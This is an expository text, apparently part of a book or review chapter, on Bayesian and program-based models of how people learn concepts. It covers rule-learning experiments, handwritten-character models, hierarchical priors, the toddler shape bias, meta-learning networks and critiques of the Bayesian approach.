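In an online experiment, 1,596 people tried to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. On each of 25 rounds, a participant saw a set of one to five coloured shapes, judged which were wudsy and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. A computer generated the sets at random so that participants wouldn't think a teacher had chosen them. Of the 108 concepts that "wudsy" could stand for, 34 needed only features and connectives, such as "circle or blue". In the others, whether an object was wudsy depended on the rest of the set, as in "the largest blue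 object" or "every other object with the same shape is blue".

People were right 78% of the time on average, compared with 56% for guessing. They learned simple concepts quickly and barely learned some others. Individuals often improved suddenly, making mistakes until some point and then answering almost perfectly, so the smooth curves for the whole group hide jumps from one rule to another.

Piantadosi and colleagues fitted models with different vocabularies to one sequence of sets for each concept and tested them on another. The table shows some results for the concepts that need only features and connectives. The first column of figures shows how much of the variation in people's answers to individual objects each model explained, and the second shows how much of the variation in the concepts' difficulty it explained.

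| Model | Individual answers | Difficulty of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | 88% | 60% |
| "And", "or", "not" | 87% | 70% |
| Only "not both" | 84% | 61% |
| The first vocabulary, without a preference for short rules | 77% | 6% |
| Similarity to earlier sets | 55% | 15% |
| Single features, with no connectives | 54% | 14% |

The largest vocabulary made the best predictions by the main statistical measure, but the experiment could not reliably distinguish it from a vocabulary of just "and", "or" and "not". The results did provide evidence against building every rule from "not both", a single connective that can express all the others. The evidence for a preference for short rules was stronger, because without that preference the model could hardly predict which concepts people would find difficult.

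For the full set of 108 concepts, the best model also needed ways to compare objects by shape, colour and size, and three *quantifiers*, operations that range over a whole set: "there exists", "for all" and "there is at most one". It explained 66% of the variation in individual answers, compared with 58% for a model with only the connectives. Adding quantifiers over properties, as in "there is some colour that all the objects share", made the predictions worse. People can understand such rules, so the finding is about which rules come naturally to them in a task like this one.

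The best-fitting learners were some way from ideal. They treated the labels as though about half were random, and gave an example from ten steps back roughly a tenth of the weight of a recent one. Both adjustments help the model match people who forget examples or lose concentration, but they make it less clear how much of the match comes from the rules.

Some participants did well by learning the wrong rule. If wudsy means "blue, and the same shape as another object", then "blue" gives the right answer most of the time, and people's errors suggest that many learned only that part. The model had similar trouble with "exactly one other object is the same colour", which one of the simpler vocabularies can express only with two quantifiers. After all 25 sets, the model with that vocabulary still ranked "another object is the same colour" higher. The intended concept was in its hypothesis space,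 but with a prior too low for the examples to overcome.

### Handwritten characters as programs

A rule specifies which objects belong to a category, and a short program can also generate new members. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum applied this idea to learning a written character from a single example, in the *Science* paper *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They had collected a data set called Omniglot, which contains 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, each drawn by 20 people.

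In their model, the concept of a character is a small program for drawing it. The program sets the number of strokes, builds each stroke from a stock of common pen movements, and specifies how each stroke connects to earlier ones, for example by starting at the end of one or partway along it. Running the program twice gives two slightly different drawings, like two attempts by the same person. The model learns from other alphabets which movements and connections are common, and uses this knowledge as its priors. Given one image of a new character, it searches for programs that could plausibly have produced that image. It then scores another image by the probability that the same programs would produce it.

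In the main test, people and machines saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find a second drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for the model, 13.5% for a standard image-recognition network, and 8.0% for a network designed to compare pairs of images. Limiting the model to one stroke per character raised its error rate to 14.0%, which means that building characters out of parts accounted for much of its success.

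The model also had to draw new examples of characters it had seen once. Judges who compared its drawings with people's could tell which were which only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the model's designers had built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes, and had trained it on records of how people moved the pen. It could not have learned "dog" from a photograph, because the programs in its hypothesis space could only draw pen strokes.

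In a 2019 review, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum reported that two later systems, trained on the original set of alphabets, still had error rates of 7.3% and 13.7% on the same test. Another network, the attentive recurrent comparator, had an error rate of 1.5%, lower than people's, but it was trained on a larger and artificially varied set of images. A system can therefore recognize a character from one example without writing programs. The program model's advantages were that it needed less background experience and used one representation for both recognizing and drawing.

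### Finding a rule without trying them all

A grammar defines an infinite set of rules, but a learner still has to find a good one. Piantadosi and colleagues noticed that at any moment about ten rules had nearly all of the posterior probability, so a learner who considered just those would do almost as well as an ideal learner. But their computer took 250,000 search steps to find them for each number of examples, while a person has only a few seconds.

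A learner can save effort by reusing earlier discoveries, which Bonan Zhao, Christopher Lucas and Neil Bramley (2024) call *conceptual bootstrapping*. Their model stores a useful piece of a rule and then treats it as a single unit. In the small grammar, storing "blue or circle" as a seventh feature would raise its prior from 1/864 to 1/14 and make everything built from it easier to find.

This predicts that changing the order of the same examples should change what people learn. Zhao and her colleagues tested the prediction with 570 people in four experiments. One object changed the length of another. The rule was to multiply the second object's length by the number of stripes on the first, then subtract the number of spots on the first. People who first saw cases that revealed the multiplication could store that part and add the subtraction later. People who saw the complicated cases first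 tended to form a makeshift rule, and many kept it after seeing the simpler cases.

A Bayesian learner with unlimited time would reach the same conclusion in either order. The order effects are therefore evidence that people build concepts step by step from what they already have, and a reason for teachers to consider the order of examples as well as their content.

In a model by Joshua Rule, Steven Piantadosi and colleagues (2024), the learner searches for a series of revisions that turns a poor program into a good one. It might begin by memorizing the examples, then put a variable in place of a detail that differs between them, then make the program apply itself repeatedly. A few such revisions can produce a program that would take a very long time to find by adding one symbol at a time.

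They tested the approach on 100 rules for transforming lists of numbers. It matched people's learning better than the alternatives did, with far less search. It reached the median person's performance with an amount of computation that fell within cautious estimates of how much thinking people could have done in the time. This makes the proposal feasible, but it is not direct evidence that people revise rules this way.

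In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Kevin Ellis (2023) used a language model, a network trained to continue text, to search for concepts. The language model generates possible concepts in English from the examples. A program translates each one into code that can check which objects the concept covers, and the system then uses Bayes' rule to weigh the candidates against one another. With a prior estimated from people's answers, the system predicted human judgements in both the number game and the wudsy task.

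The hypothesis space now includes anything a sentence can express, but in practice the learner considers only the hypotheses the language model generates. English is also less precise than a formal grammar. In the wudsy experiment, people who had to learn "the single tallest object" and people who had to learn "any object tied for tallest" both described their concept as "tallest".

Wen-Ding Li, Keya Hu and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Ellis, compared writing a rule with predicting the answer directly. They trained networks of the same design on puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a transformation. One network wrote a program for the transformation, and another produced the answer grid without stating a rule. The two solved different puzzles. Programs worked better for exact calculations and combinations of several ideas, while direct prediction worked better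 for looser visual patterns, which are hard to put into code.

In their 2026 work on hybrid models, Lake and colleagues replaced the search over rules with training done in advance. They drew rules at random from a grammar, generated labelled examples for each, and trained a network to predict missing labels. The trained network predicts labels in one pass, without evaluating any rules. In the number game, its predictions for new sets correlated 0.997 with the exact Bayesian predictions.

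For the wudsy task, the network trained on 200,000 such exercises, none of which happened to use a rule equivalent to "the largest blue object". When later given examples of that concept, the network partly accepted a blue object that was not the largest, as if "blue" were still a plausible rule. People given the same examples did the same.

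## How learners acquire the right expectations about concepts

The learners in the last section started with a tree, a grammar or a set of pen strokes that a modeller had chosen. Nobody chooses this starting knowledge for a child, so the third question Tenenbaum and colleagues raise is how people acquire it. They answer that people infer it from experience, much as they infer the meaning of a single word, but at a more abstract level.

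### Bags of marbles

Nelson Goodman, the inventor of "grue", also described a stack of bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags and finds that some hold only black marbles and the others only white. The first marble from a new bag is black. It is reasonable to expect that the rest are black too, because every bag so far has held a single colour. Without that pattern, one marble would normally be weak evidence about a whole bag. Goodman called a general belief such as "each bag holds a single colour" an *overhypothesis*. It narrows the possibilities for a new bag to all black, all white, all green and so on, without specifying which.

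*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) described such beliefs with two numbers. The base rate, β, is the share of black marbles in the whole stack. The concentration, α, measures how closely each bag resembles the whole stack. Nearly every bag is almost all one colour if α is low, while every bag has roughly the same mixture if α is high.

In effect, a learner approaches a new bag as if they had already drawn α imaginary marbles from it, a share β of them black. After *n* real marbles, *k* of them black, the probability that the next is black is

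$$P(\text{next is black}) = \frac{\alpha\beta + k}{\alpha + n}$$

Suppose that half the marbles in the stack are black and that the learner has drawn one black marble from the new bag. If each earlier bag held marbles of only one colour, so that α is 0.1, the next marble is black with probability (0.05 + 1)/(0.1 + 1), or 0.95. If the earlier bags were mixed and α is 10, the probability is only (5 + 1)/(10 + 1), or 0.55. The learner would have to draw 90 black marbles in a row from the new bag to raise that probability to 0.95.

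The learner has to work out α from the earlier bags. With the same numbers, two marbles from one bag match with probability 0.95 if α is 0.1, and 0.55 if α is 10. Each matching pair therefore favours the lower value by 1.75 to 1, and each mismatched pair the higher value by 10 to 1. One matching pair from each of 20 bags favours the lower value by more than 70,000 to 1. The same reasoning applies in the full model, which considers all possible values of α and β.

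Kemp and his colleagues also asked how best to teach the model that bags are uniform with only 64 marbles. The model learned most when it saw two marbles from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags reveals a lot about those two but little about bags in general, and drawing one from each of 64 bags is useless because a single marble can't show whether a bag is mixed. Psychologists could test the model's prediction on children by varying how many examples of each category the children see.

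People reason roughly this way. In a 1983 experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe, the Barratos. They concluded that most Barratos were brown-skinned but estimated that far fewer were obese. Many explained that weight varies within a tribe while skin colour does not.

Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 invented tribes. Members of each tribe all had the same skin colour, but only 10% to 40% of them were obese. Given one obese, brown-skinned member of a new tribe, the model estimated that about 99% of the tribe was brown-skinned, but it needed many more examples before it predicted that most of the tribe was obese. A version with fixed α and β could not use the earlier tribes to make predictions about a new one, and it estimated 75% for both features. The comparison shows the effect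 of learning an overhypothesis, but not how the participants acquired their beliefs about tribes, since they never saw the model's data.

A learner can also apply an overhypothesis to features they have never encountered. After drawing their first green marble, a learner who believes that each bag contains only one color will expect the rest of that bag to be green, but a learner who believes that each bag is either all black or all white will not know what to expect. A child who knows that animals of one species tend to make the same sound can hear one horse neigh and conclude that other horses neigh too.

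### Teaching toddlers the shape bias

In 1988 Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed preschool children a roughly U-shaped wooden object, called it a "dax", and asked which other unfamiliar objects were daxes. The children picked objects of the same shape, even when the size or material was very different. This tendency is called the *shape bias*. In the marble model, each name corresponds to a bag, and shape has a low α while colour and texture each have a high α.

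In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tried to teach the bias to 17-month-olds, who are normally too young to show it. Once a week for seven weeks, eight children played with four pairs of objects. The two objects in each pair had the same shape and the same made-up name, such as "zup", but differed in colour, texture and size. The experimenter named each object at least ten times in a session. She also briefly showed a third object of a different shape and said it was not a zup.

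In the eighth week, the experimenter held up a zup and asked the children to find another among three new objects. One matched it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. A week later, she repeated the test with new names and objects. Only the second test required an overhypothesis, because the children had no earlier examples of those names. Eight other children took both tests without training.

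A second experiment repeated the training for six weeks and added two comparison groups, again with eight children in each group. One comparison group played with the same pairs but heard no names. The other heard names for pairs that matched in colour or texture instead of shape. The table shows how often children chose the object with the matching shape. Guessing would give 33%.

| Training | Trained categories | New names and objects |
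|---|---|---|
| Named pairs with the same shape | 88% | 70% |
| None | 36% | 34% |
| Named pairs with the same shape, repeated | 66% | 65% |
| The same pairs without names | 62% | 32% |
| Named pairs with the same colour or texture | 67%, by colour or texture | 34% |

The trained children also learned more words at home. Over eight weeks, their parents reported an average of 41.4 new object names, compared with 13.8 for the untrained children, while both groups learned other kinds of words at similar rates. Watching the sessions might have led parents to encourage naming at home or notice more new words. The second experiment makes this explanation less likely, because parents in the colour-and-texture group had watched just as much naming, yet their children's vocabularies grew more slowly. The groups were very small, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

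Kemp and colleagues gave their model the same four categories, and it also preferred shape matches in both tests. Two objects per name were enough, as in the marble simulation. But the researchers had already coded shape, colour, texture and size as separate features, so the model only had to learn which one mattered, not how to identify shape.

The children who heard no names did not acquire the general bias, which is a problem for the model. The pairs contain the same evidence about shape whether or not anyone names them, so the model predicts that these children would acquire the bias too, as long as they understood which objects belonged together. They may not have understood this, because seeing two similar objects go into a wagon could make their shape more noticeable without suggesting that they are the same kind of thing. Smith and her colleagues concluded instead that hearing names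 is crucial. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling children that two objects are the same kind of thing without naming them.

A child must also learn when not to use shape. *Mud* and *sand* name substances, and sand is still sand in any shape. Kemp and his colleagues therefore extended the model to sort categories into groups, each with its own α and β, without fixing the number of groups in advance. After two examples from each of four categories, the model separated solid objects from non-solid substances. It then generalized new names for solid objects by shape and new names for substances by material.

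### Several levels at once

The marble model is a simple *hierarchical Bayesian model*, in which hypotheses at one level determine the prior for the level below. The bottom level is the mixture in each bag. The middle level is α and β, which determine what mixtures to expect, and the top level is a prior over α and β. Evidence from the marbles changes beliefs about the mixtures and about α and β at the same time.

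Learning a prior itself requires a prior, which could lead to an infinite regress. Kemp and his colleagues stop the regress by fixing the top level in advance. They hope the top-level assumptions can be so simple or general that nobody would object to treating them as innate. At the top level of the marble model, they assume only that all base rates are equally likely and that low concentrations are somewhat more likely than high ones.

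A higher level can also contain different kinds of structure. In 2008 Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum published a program for discovering *structural form*, which means whether a tree, a line, a ring or some other arrangement best describes a domain. The program considered eight forms, most of which a single simple rule for growing a graph could generate. It looked for the form *F* and the particular structure *S* that together had the highest posterior, given a table of data *D*:

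$$P(S, F \mid D) \propto P(D \mid S)\,P(S \mid F)\,P(F)$$

The term *P*(*D* | *S*) is high when objects close together in the structure have similar features. The term *P*(*S* | *F*) is higher for simple structures that fit the form, which keeps the program from adding connections until it matches every detail of the data.

Tenenbaum and colleagues report that the program arranged animals in a tree and US Supreme Court judges on a line from left to right according to their votes. It arranged colours in a ring and the world's cities on a cylinder, roughly by latitude and longitude. A learner who can compare these forms doesn't have to assume a tree before seeing any data. This helps avoid the mistake in the last section, where a learner who could consider only branches of a tree misunderstood "pet".

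The program's success shows that data about a domain can reveal its form. It is weaker evidence about children, because the modellers supplied the possible forms and chose which features to put in the table. Children do seem to change the form they use as they learn. According to Tenenbaum and his colleagues, children first assume that names divide objects into non-overlapping groups, and only later discover that categories such as dogs and animals belong in a hierarchy.

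### Learning the general pattern before the details

In a hierarchical model, a learner can discover what many categories have in common before mastering any particular one. Suppose the learner draws two marbles from each of 32 bags in a stack and gets 22 mixed pairs, five white pairs and five black pairs. Two marbles are weak evidence about any one bag, but together the 64 marbles are good evidence that bags in the stack contain both colors.

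Tenenbaum and colleagues call this *the blessing of abstraction*. They illustrate it with a simulation of the 16 medical conditions from the last section, six diseases and ten symptoms. The learner sees which conditions each patient has and must work out which cause which. A learner with no higher level found almost none of the true causal links from 20 patients. With 80 patients it still inferred false links, and it needed about 1,000 to recover the whole network.

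Another learner could also infer that the conditions fall into classes, with links running from one class to another. After 20 patients, it had discovered the two classes and the direction of the links, but not which disease caused which symptom. After 80, it had identified the network almost perfectly. It learned faster than the simpler learner, even though it had more to learn, because every patient and every pair of conditions provided evidence about the two classes.

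The advantage depends on the domain having a pattern, as the true network in the simulation did with its two classes. An overhypothesis can mislead learners when the pattern has exceptions. A learner who has opened many uniform bags and then draws one black marble from a mixed bag will put the probability that the next is black at 0.95, and will be more confidently wrong than someone who has opened no other bags from the stack.

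The blessing of abstraction also weakens a common argument for innate knowledge. According to that argument, if infants know something general about objects before they know much about particular ones, they were born knowing it. Kemp and his colleagues reply that infants might have learned it from many observations that were individually hard to interpret. For example, Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough argued in 1993 that infants distinguish animals from vehicles before they distinguish rabbits from other animals, and either innate knowledge or learning could explain that order.

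### Inborn constraints or trained attention

The doctoral thesis *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings* takes the nativist view that children are born with constraints on what a noun can mean. In its experiments, two-year-olds extended a new word for a solid object to things of the same shape, but extended a new word for a non-solid substance to more of the same substance. According to the thesis, children assume from the start that a word names a kind of object or a kind of substance, so they do not consider colour and other properties.

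*Associationists* attribute the same behaviour to learned links between words and features. Smith and colleagues argue that hearing names for similarly shaped things trains a child to attend to shape whenever someone names an object. They suggest that children may not need built-in constraints to solve Quine's "gavagai" problem. Their training results support the claim that experience can produce a shape bias early, but children could still be born with other assumptions, for example that words name whole objects.

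Differences between languages also suggest that children learn their expectations about concepts. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, describe experiments with new objects that had animal-like features, such as eyes. English-speaking two-year-olds applied an object's name to other objects of similar shape, while Japanese-speaking two-year-olds used both shape and texture. Japanese grammar regularly marks the difference between animate and inanimate things, whereas English grammar marks the difference between countable objects and substances. They also report that the number of words a child says predicts the shape bias better than age does.

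The evidence on how the shape bias develops is mixed. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a meta-analysis of 71 studies, confirmed that the bias exists but found no support for a change with age. If children learn the bias over several years, it should grow stronger as they get older. However, sampling error could explain only 5% of the variation between the studies' results, and differences in method could hide a trend. Most of the children spoke English, so the meta-analysis could not settle whether the bias depends on language.

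In 2005, Eliana Colunga and Linda Smith built an associationist alternative to the hierarchical model, a neural network that learned a shape bias for solids and a material bias for non-solids. Kemp and colleagues object that such a network does not keep general knowledge separate from particular knowledge, which makes it hard to find out what the network has learned. They also doubt that the approach extends well to trees or grammars. But the network has the advantage of describing a possible learning process, while the marble model describes only what a learner should conclude from the data.

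Nativists can object that a program which picks one of eight forms has not acquired anything new, because it started with all eight. Kemp and his colleagues answer that "hypothesis space" has two meanings. It can mean everything a learner could ever come to believe, which is fixed for any learner, including a neural network that grows new units. It can also mean the candidates the learner is considering now, which can change. The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle how much the fixed space has to contain.

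Nativists and empiricists disagree less than their labels suggest about whether constraints on learning are innate. In *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, Kemp (2007) accepts that some constraints are innate and considers it almost certain that others are learned. It is harder to say whether concepts as basic as "object", "agent" and "cause" are innate or learned. A hierarchical model can learn an abstract concept of cause from small samples of several causal systems, but it starts with a logical language for stating possible laws. Tenenbaum and his colleagues leave open whether children learn the concept this way.

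### Networks that practise on many small tasks

A neural network can acquire something like a prior without anyone building α, β or a tree into it. In *meta-learning*, a network trains on many small learning tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. In the marble case, each task would be a new bag. The network would see a few marbles and predict the next one, and a training procedure would adjust its connections to make the correct answer more probable.

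On average, Bayesian predictions based on the mix of bags in training are the best for this purpose. A network trained enough on nearly uniform bags should therefore give a probability close to 0.95 after one black marble, and one trained on mixed bags should give about 0.55. The number-game network that Lake, Jagadish and Jiang trained on rules from a grammar worked this way.

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used meta-learning in a 2023 *Nature* paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. Critics had long argued that neural networks cannot combine familiar parts in new ways as people do. Lake and Baroni taught 25 people a small invented language in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", "dax fep" means three red circles. After 14 examples, people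 interpreted new combinations correctly about 81% of the time.

The network practised on 100,000 tasks of this kind, each with different meanings for the words, and then scored about 82% on the same test. It also made similar mistakes, such as treating every word as the name of one circle. But Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into its training answers, so the match in errors is weaker evidence than the match in accuracy. The network also failed at types of generalization it had not practised, such as producing sequences longer than its training examples on a standard benchmark.

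In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) used meta-learning to transfer a chosen prior into a neural network. They started with a Bayesian prior over simple artificial languages, each a set of strings that follow a pattern, such as "ab" repeated any number of times. They drew thousands of languages from this prior and trained the network to learn each one from a few strings. This gave the network starting connections from which it could learn a new language quickly.

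On a new task, Lake and Baroni's network took the examples as input and kept its connections fixed, whereas McCoy and Griffiths's network kept adjusting its connections. On artificial languages, McCoy and Griffiths's network learned from about as few examples as a Bayesian model, and from far fewer than an ordinary network of the same design needed. It could also learn from millions of words of English spoken to children, which would be too much data for the Bayesian model to process, and it did slightly better on this data than the ordinary network.

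These experiments show that a network of adjustable connections can have strong and specific expectations, contrary to an old claim. The expectations depend on the practice tasks, which researchers designed in both cases. Lake and Baroni's network needed 100,000 tasks with clear boundaries and answers, while Smith's toddlers picked up a shape bias from four categories and less than two and a half hours of play. But the toddlers already had 17 months of experience and a brain shaped by evolution. The network's practice phase could stand for either or both of these, so a network that ends up behaving like a child doesn't show how much of the child's expectations were innate.

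## Does the Bayesian account explain human learning or redescribe it?

A Bayesian model, too, can match people's behaviour without working the way people do. If people narrow a word's meaning as a model predicts, they may be weighing hypotheses by size, or doing something else that gives similar answers. Psychologists and computer scientists have raised four objections to Bayesian models that bear directly on concept learning.

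Much of the dispute depends on what kind of explanation a Bayesian model offers. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels. The *computational* level describes the problem a system must solve and what a good solution looks like. The *algorithmic* level describes the steps the system takes, and the *implementation* level describes the neurons or circuits that carry them out. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, place most Bayesian models at the computational level. They compare these models to aerodynamics, which helps to explain how birds fly without describing bone or muscle.

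Other researchers make stronger claims for the Bayesian account. Tenenbaum and colleagues aim somewhere between the computational and algorithmic levels, because the learner in their models reasons from its own developing understanding of the world. Gopnik, in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, proposes that Bayesian inference is one of the mechanisms by which children learn. That claim needs stronger evidence, because a theory of mechanism has to fit how long people take, how much they can remember and what mistakes they make.

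### Priors and likelihoods that could fit anything

The best-known objection is that Bayesian models are too flexible. Bowers and Davis develop it at length in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*.

1. A Bayesian model's predictions depend on its priors, its likelihoods and, when the learner has to act, the value it places on each outcome.
2. Modellers often choose or change these after seeing the data.
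3. With that much freedom, they could have matched the opposite result equally well.
4. A close match is therefore weak evidence that people reason in a Bayesian way.

One of their examples comes from vision. Moving objects seem slower at low contrast, as in fog. In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained this by proposing that people have a prior belief that most things move slowly, and rely on it more when the evidence is poor. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior. Other researchers later found that fast objects can seem even faster at low contrast. Simoncelli and a colleague replied that a prior rising again at high speeds would fit that result too.

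In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) argue that much Bayesian research tries to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, leaving out psychological and neural processes, and they compare it to behaviourism. A modeller who ignores those processes also can't use them to constrain the choice of priors and likelihoods.

Modelers have as much room for choice in likelihoods as in priors. In a 2006 study, Thomas Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how much a film would earn in total if it had taken $10 million so far. They based the priors on real records. For the likelihood, they assumed that the question was equally likely to come up at any point in a film's earnings. Marcus and Davis (2013) object in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* that successful films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight*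 took $158 million of its eventual $533 million in its first three days, so hardly anyone could have heard that it had made $10 million.

In another question, people guessed the length of a poem after hearing that a friend's favourite line was line 5. The model assumed that favourite lines are spread evenly through poems. In a collection that Marcus and Davis checked, favourite lines were generally first or last lines, and last lines were about twice as common. If that is typical, line 5 is probably the last line of the poem. As with the kennel of Dalmatians, the right answer depends on how the example came to the learner's attention.

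Marcus and Davis also question how models turn beliefs into choices. In an experiment by Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, people considered how to refer to a blue circle beside a blue square and a green square. "Circle" applies to one object and "blue" to two. In Frank and Goodman's model, speakers choose words in proportion to how specific the words are, so they should say "circle" two thirds of the time. Participants divided $100 between the words to bet on which they would say, and put an average of 67% on "circle", closely matching the prediction. But speakers who always chose the more specific word would never say "blue". The instruction to divide the money may also have encouraged mixed answers. Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching relies on a similar proportional rule.

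Griffiths and colleagues reply that critics who make this charge confuse models with frameworks. A framework, such as Bayesian inference or connectionism, is a set of tools for building models, and scientists judge it by how useful those models are. No single experiment can refute a framework, but a particular Bayesian model makes predictions that can fail. They add that other frameworks have as many adjustable parts. Someone who builds a neural network chooses its architecture, learning procedure and training data, and these choices are harder to see than a prior that the modeller must write down.

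They also deny that they aim to show people are optimal, and argue that comparing people with an ideal solution helps explain why people behave as they do. Bowers and Davis (2012) reply that, in practice, researchers also treat a model's success as evidence of optimality. In 2015, Goodman, Frank and several co-authors replied to Marcus and Davis, defending the proportional rule as a standard assumption about human choice that they had not invented for one experiment.

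Research on word learning supports both sides. Jenkins and colleagues' results with children who knew more categories show that Xu and Tenenbaum's model can fail. But a defender can rescue the model by adding the assumption that children are reluctant to give two words the same meaning, the sort of repair Bowers and Davis criticize. This assumption will do little to support the model until it passes its own test.

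Predictions about the direction of an effect are less open to the objection than close numerical fits. Sanjana and Tenenbaum found that people thought horses less likely to catch a disease after seeing three sick chimpanzees than after seeing one. If the candidates are nested categories such as chimpanzees, primates and mammals, the size principle predicts this change under almost any prior.

### Too much calculation for a brain

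Bayes' rule requires the learner to consider every hypothesis. In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued that people can't be carrying out exact Bayesian inference in many richly structured models. They reasoned that people reach conclusions quickly and with limited memory, but that the time needed for exact inference in these models grows so fast with the size of the problem that no physical device could do it fast enough. The claim about time depends on a mathematical conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

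Griffiths and colleagues accept this conclusion and use smell as an example. People have about 1,000 olfactory receptors. Even if each could only be on or off, there would be $2^{1000}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{301}$. They argue that people must therefore approximate the ideal answer.

Kwisthout and his colleagues had anticipated this reply in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure*. For unrestricted problems, finding even an approximately correct answer can be as hard as finding the exact one. An approximation is fast only when the problem has helpful structure, so a modeller has to say what that structure is and show that everyday problems have it.

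One proposed approximation is to draw a few hypotheses at random, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability, and act on those alone. Edward Vul and colleagues, in *One and Done?* (2014), argued that a single sample is often enough. A small calculation shows why. Suppose a learner has to choose between two answers and the first has posterior probability *p*. The learner draws an odd number of samples, *k*, and goes with the majority. If all values of *p* are equally common, the average chance of being right is

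$$\frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{4(k+2)}$$

The learner would answer correctly 66.7% of the time with one sample, 70% with three and 71.4% with five. Unlimited samples would give 75%, so the learner loses only about eight percentage points by stopping at one. Extra samples also take time, so a learner who makes many such decisions gets the most correct answers per minute by drawing a single sample for each, unless the rest of each decision takes more than 39 times as long as drawing a sample.

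The proposal changes how we should interpret the number game. In the earlier example with four hypotheses, 32 had a 0.66 probability of belonging to the concept after the single example 16. If each player sampled one hypothesis and followed it, about two thirds of them would accept 32. The group's answers would look as though people averaged over hypotheses, although no individual did. This fits well with Piantadosi and colleagues' finding that individuals often learn a rule suddenly while the group improves smoothly.

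Griffiths and colleagues cite two further studies in which the spread of people's answers resembled the posterior: the 2006 prediction study and a category-learning task in which Goodman and colleagues looked at which rules people chose. A learner who always gave the most probable answer would not produce such a spread, but a group of people with different priors could, even if each person gave the answer they found most probable.

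Repeated guesses from the same person help distinguish these explanations. In 2008 Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. We would expect this if each guess is partly a new sample, but the result is not decisive, because averaging would also reduce random errors in reporting a fixed estimate.

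Another approximation is to keep one hypothesis until the evidence counts against it. In 2014 Elizabeth Bonawitz, Stephanie Denison, Alison Gopnik and Thomas Griffiths described a version called *win-stay, lose-sample*. After each example, the learner keeps its current hypothesis with a probability proportional to the likelihood of that example under that hypothesis. Otherwise, it draws a new hypothesis from the updated posterior.

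Sixty children who have just learned the word "horse" might be evenly divided, with 30 thinking it means "horses" and 30 thinking it means "animals". As before, a random example of the word is five times as likely to be a horse if the word means "horses". When the children are shown a horse as an example, all 30 who believe "horses" keep their hypothesis. Of the other 30, one in five, or six, keep "animals". The remaining 24 redraw from the new posterior, which is 5/6 for "horses", so 20 switch and four return to "animals". Fifty children now believe "horses" and ten believe "animals", which is the split that Bayes' rule gives, even though each child holds only one hypothesis at a time.

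The proportions always work out this way. Let *c* be the constant that turns the likelihood of an example *x* into a probability of keeping the hypothesis, and let *Z* be the average likelihood of *x* under the old beliefs. Then the probability of holding *h* after the example is

$$c\,P(x \mid h)\,P_{\text{old}}(h) + (1 - cZ)\,P_{\text{new}}(h) = P_{\text{new}}(h)$$

The first term covers learners who keep *h*, and by Bayes' rule it equals $cZ\,P_{\text{new}}(h)$. The second covers those who redraw and get *h*.

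Bonawitz and her colleagues gave preschoolers and adults two tasks about cause and effect, and asked for a new guess after each piece of evidence. Taken together, the guesses followed the posterior fairly well. Each person's guess also depended on their previous one, as the algorithm predicts. If people drew a new sample every time, their answers would vary more from one guess to the next.

Win-stay, lose-sample only partly solves the problem, because a child who redraws still has to sample from the posterior. Children redraw less often as evidence accumulates (only eight of the 60 would redraw after a second horse), but each redraw may need a search as long as the one for "wudsy" rules. Tenenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that sampling in richly structured models is possible but very slow. Methods that train a network in advance, such as meta-learning, still require computation but do most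 of it earlier, during training.

Researchers also disagree about whether such a shortcut is Bayesian. Bowers and Davis say that a Bayesian mechanism should store priors, estimate likelihoods and multiply the two for several hypotheses. A child who holds one hypothesis at a time does little of this. Bowers and Davis themselves suggest that people may simply repeat a choice until it fails, and they offer this strategy as an alternative to Bayesian accounts of choice. Griffiths and colleagues doubt that anyone holds the strict view. They cite a model that stores past examples and responds according to their similarity to the new case, which approximates Bayesian inference without explicitly representing priors or likelihoods. They consider the Bayesian analysis useful because it explains why such a mechanism works.

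They also argue that using separate mental tricks for separate questions would lead to contradictions. Someone might judge that Berlin is larger than Hamburg because Berlin is a capital, but also believe that capitals are generally smaller than other cities. The laws of probability rule out such combinations. A learner that drew a new hypothesis for every question could contradict itself in the same way, but it would stay consistent for as long as it kept the same hypothesis.

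### Trees that nobody stores

Connectionists object to the trees, rules and grammars in Bayesian models. In 2010 James McClelland and several co-authors argued that these structures only approximately describe what networks of simple units learn, and probably do not exist in the mind as separate objects. Their main premises are that people's knowledge develops gradually and is only roughly tree-like or rule-like, with many exceptions, and that such networks can learn knowledge with these properties without containing a tree or a rule.

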